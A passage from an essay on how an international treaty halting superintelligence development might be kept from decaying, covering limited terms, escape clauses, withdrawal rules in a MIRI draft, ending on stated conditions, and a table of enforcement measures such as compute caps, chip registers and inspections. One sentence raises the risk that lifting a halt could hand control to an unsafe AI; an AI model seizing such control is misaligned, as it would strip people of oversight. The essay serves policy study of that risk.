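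Governments may still need a limited term to persuade states to join when they are unsure how they will benefit. Koremenos's main example in *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001) is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which some countries without nuclear weapons would not accept as a permanent commitment in 1968. A limited first term may therefore be worth the risk if the alternative is no agreement.

Koremenos also studies escape clauses, which let a member temporarily suspend an obligation in an emergency instead of leaving the agreement. For AI, even a brief suspension could give a government enough time to build something irreversible. The MIRI draft allows flexibility more safely by letting the technical body permit particular training runs above the cap, for example for medical technology, while still monitoring them.

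Members can leave the MIRI treaty if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests, but they must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable their large clusters and chip-making equipment during that time. A former member would still face sabotage or attack if it tried to build superintelligence. A government that meant to race would probably ignore the notice period, but its refusal to hand over chips would at least warn the other members.

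The parties could instead tie the agreement's end to conditions. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which tens of thousands of people signed, calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike a fixed date, these conditions wouldn't end the prohibition just because time had run out, when lifting it could hand control to an unsafe AI. Public buy-in matters too because people might reasonably reject superintelligence for reasons other than safety, such as losing their jobs.

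But someone has to decide when those conditions are met. The sentence leaves open which scientists count, how many must agree and whether the public means Americans, Chinese people or everyone. Under the MIRI draft, lifting the restrictions would require the consent of both leading governments. Either could keep the halt in place after scientists were satisfied, and the other might then leave the agreement.

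A reasonable compromise would be a treaty that continues by default, with a scheduled decision every few years and published tests for alignment. The tests could be stricter for a handoff than for a restart. Officials would need to set them well before anyone expected to pass, because they would find it harder to choose an honest standard once they knew which side it favoured.

| Term | Cause of decay it addresses | Evidence that it works | Main weakness |
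|---|---|---|---|
| A cap that falls | Better algorithms | The ozone treaty's members tightened its limits repeatedly, but nobody has tried this with compute | Either government can block a cut |
| Limits on research | Better algorithms | Mixed: nuclear secrecy has lasted for decades, but encryption spread | A few people with ordinary computers may be enough |
| Published research | Fear of hidden breakthroughs | Argument only | Secret projects can use the methods |
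| Chip registers and audited sites | Hidden compute | International inspectors already monitor over 700 nuclear facilities | Much of the technology is unfinished, and a small hidden cluster could break the cap |
| Limits on chip production | Accumulating compute | Models suggest a large effect, but no government has tried it | It reduces the benefits of permitted AI |
| Inspections and whistleblowers | Secret breaches | The INF Treaty's inspections, and defectors from Iraq and the Soviet Union | Inspections can reveal military secrets, and defectors may come too late |
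| Destroying or sabotaging a cheater's compute | Secret breaches | Nuclear deterrence is a loose comparison | Governments may not dare to act, or may act on bad information |
| Benefits that end on leaving | Political decay | The ozone treaty's trade rules | A country that leaves may keep the technology |
| Domestic law | Political decay | American laws on chemical weapons and ozone | A government can stop enforcing it |
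| Continuation by default, with reviews | Expiry and political decay | The Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1995 | The halt may become hard to end |
| An end on stated conditions | Pressure to stop too early | None yet for AI | The parties may disagree about whether they have met the conditions |
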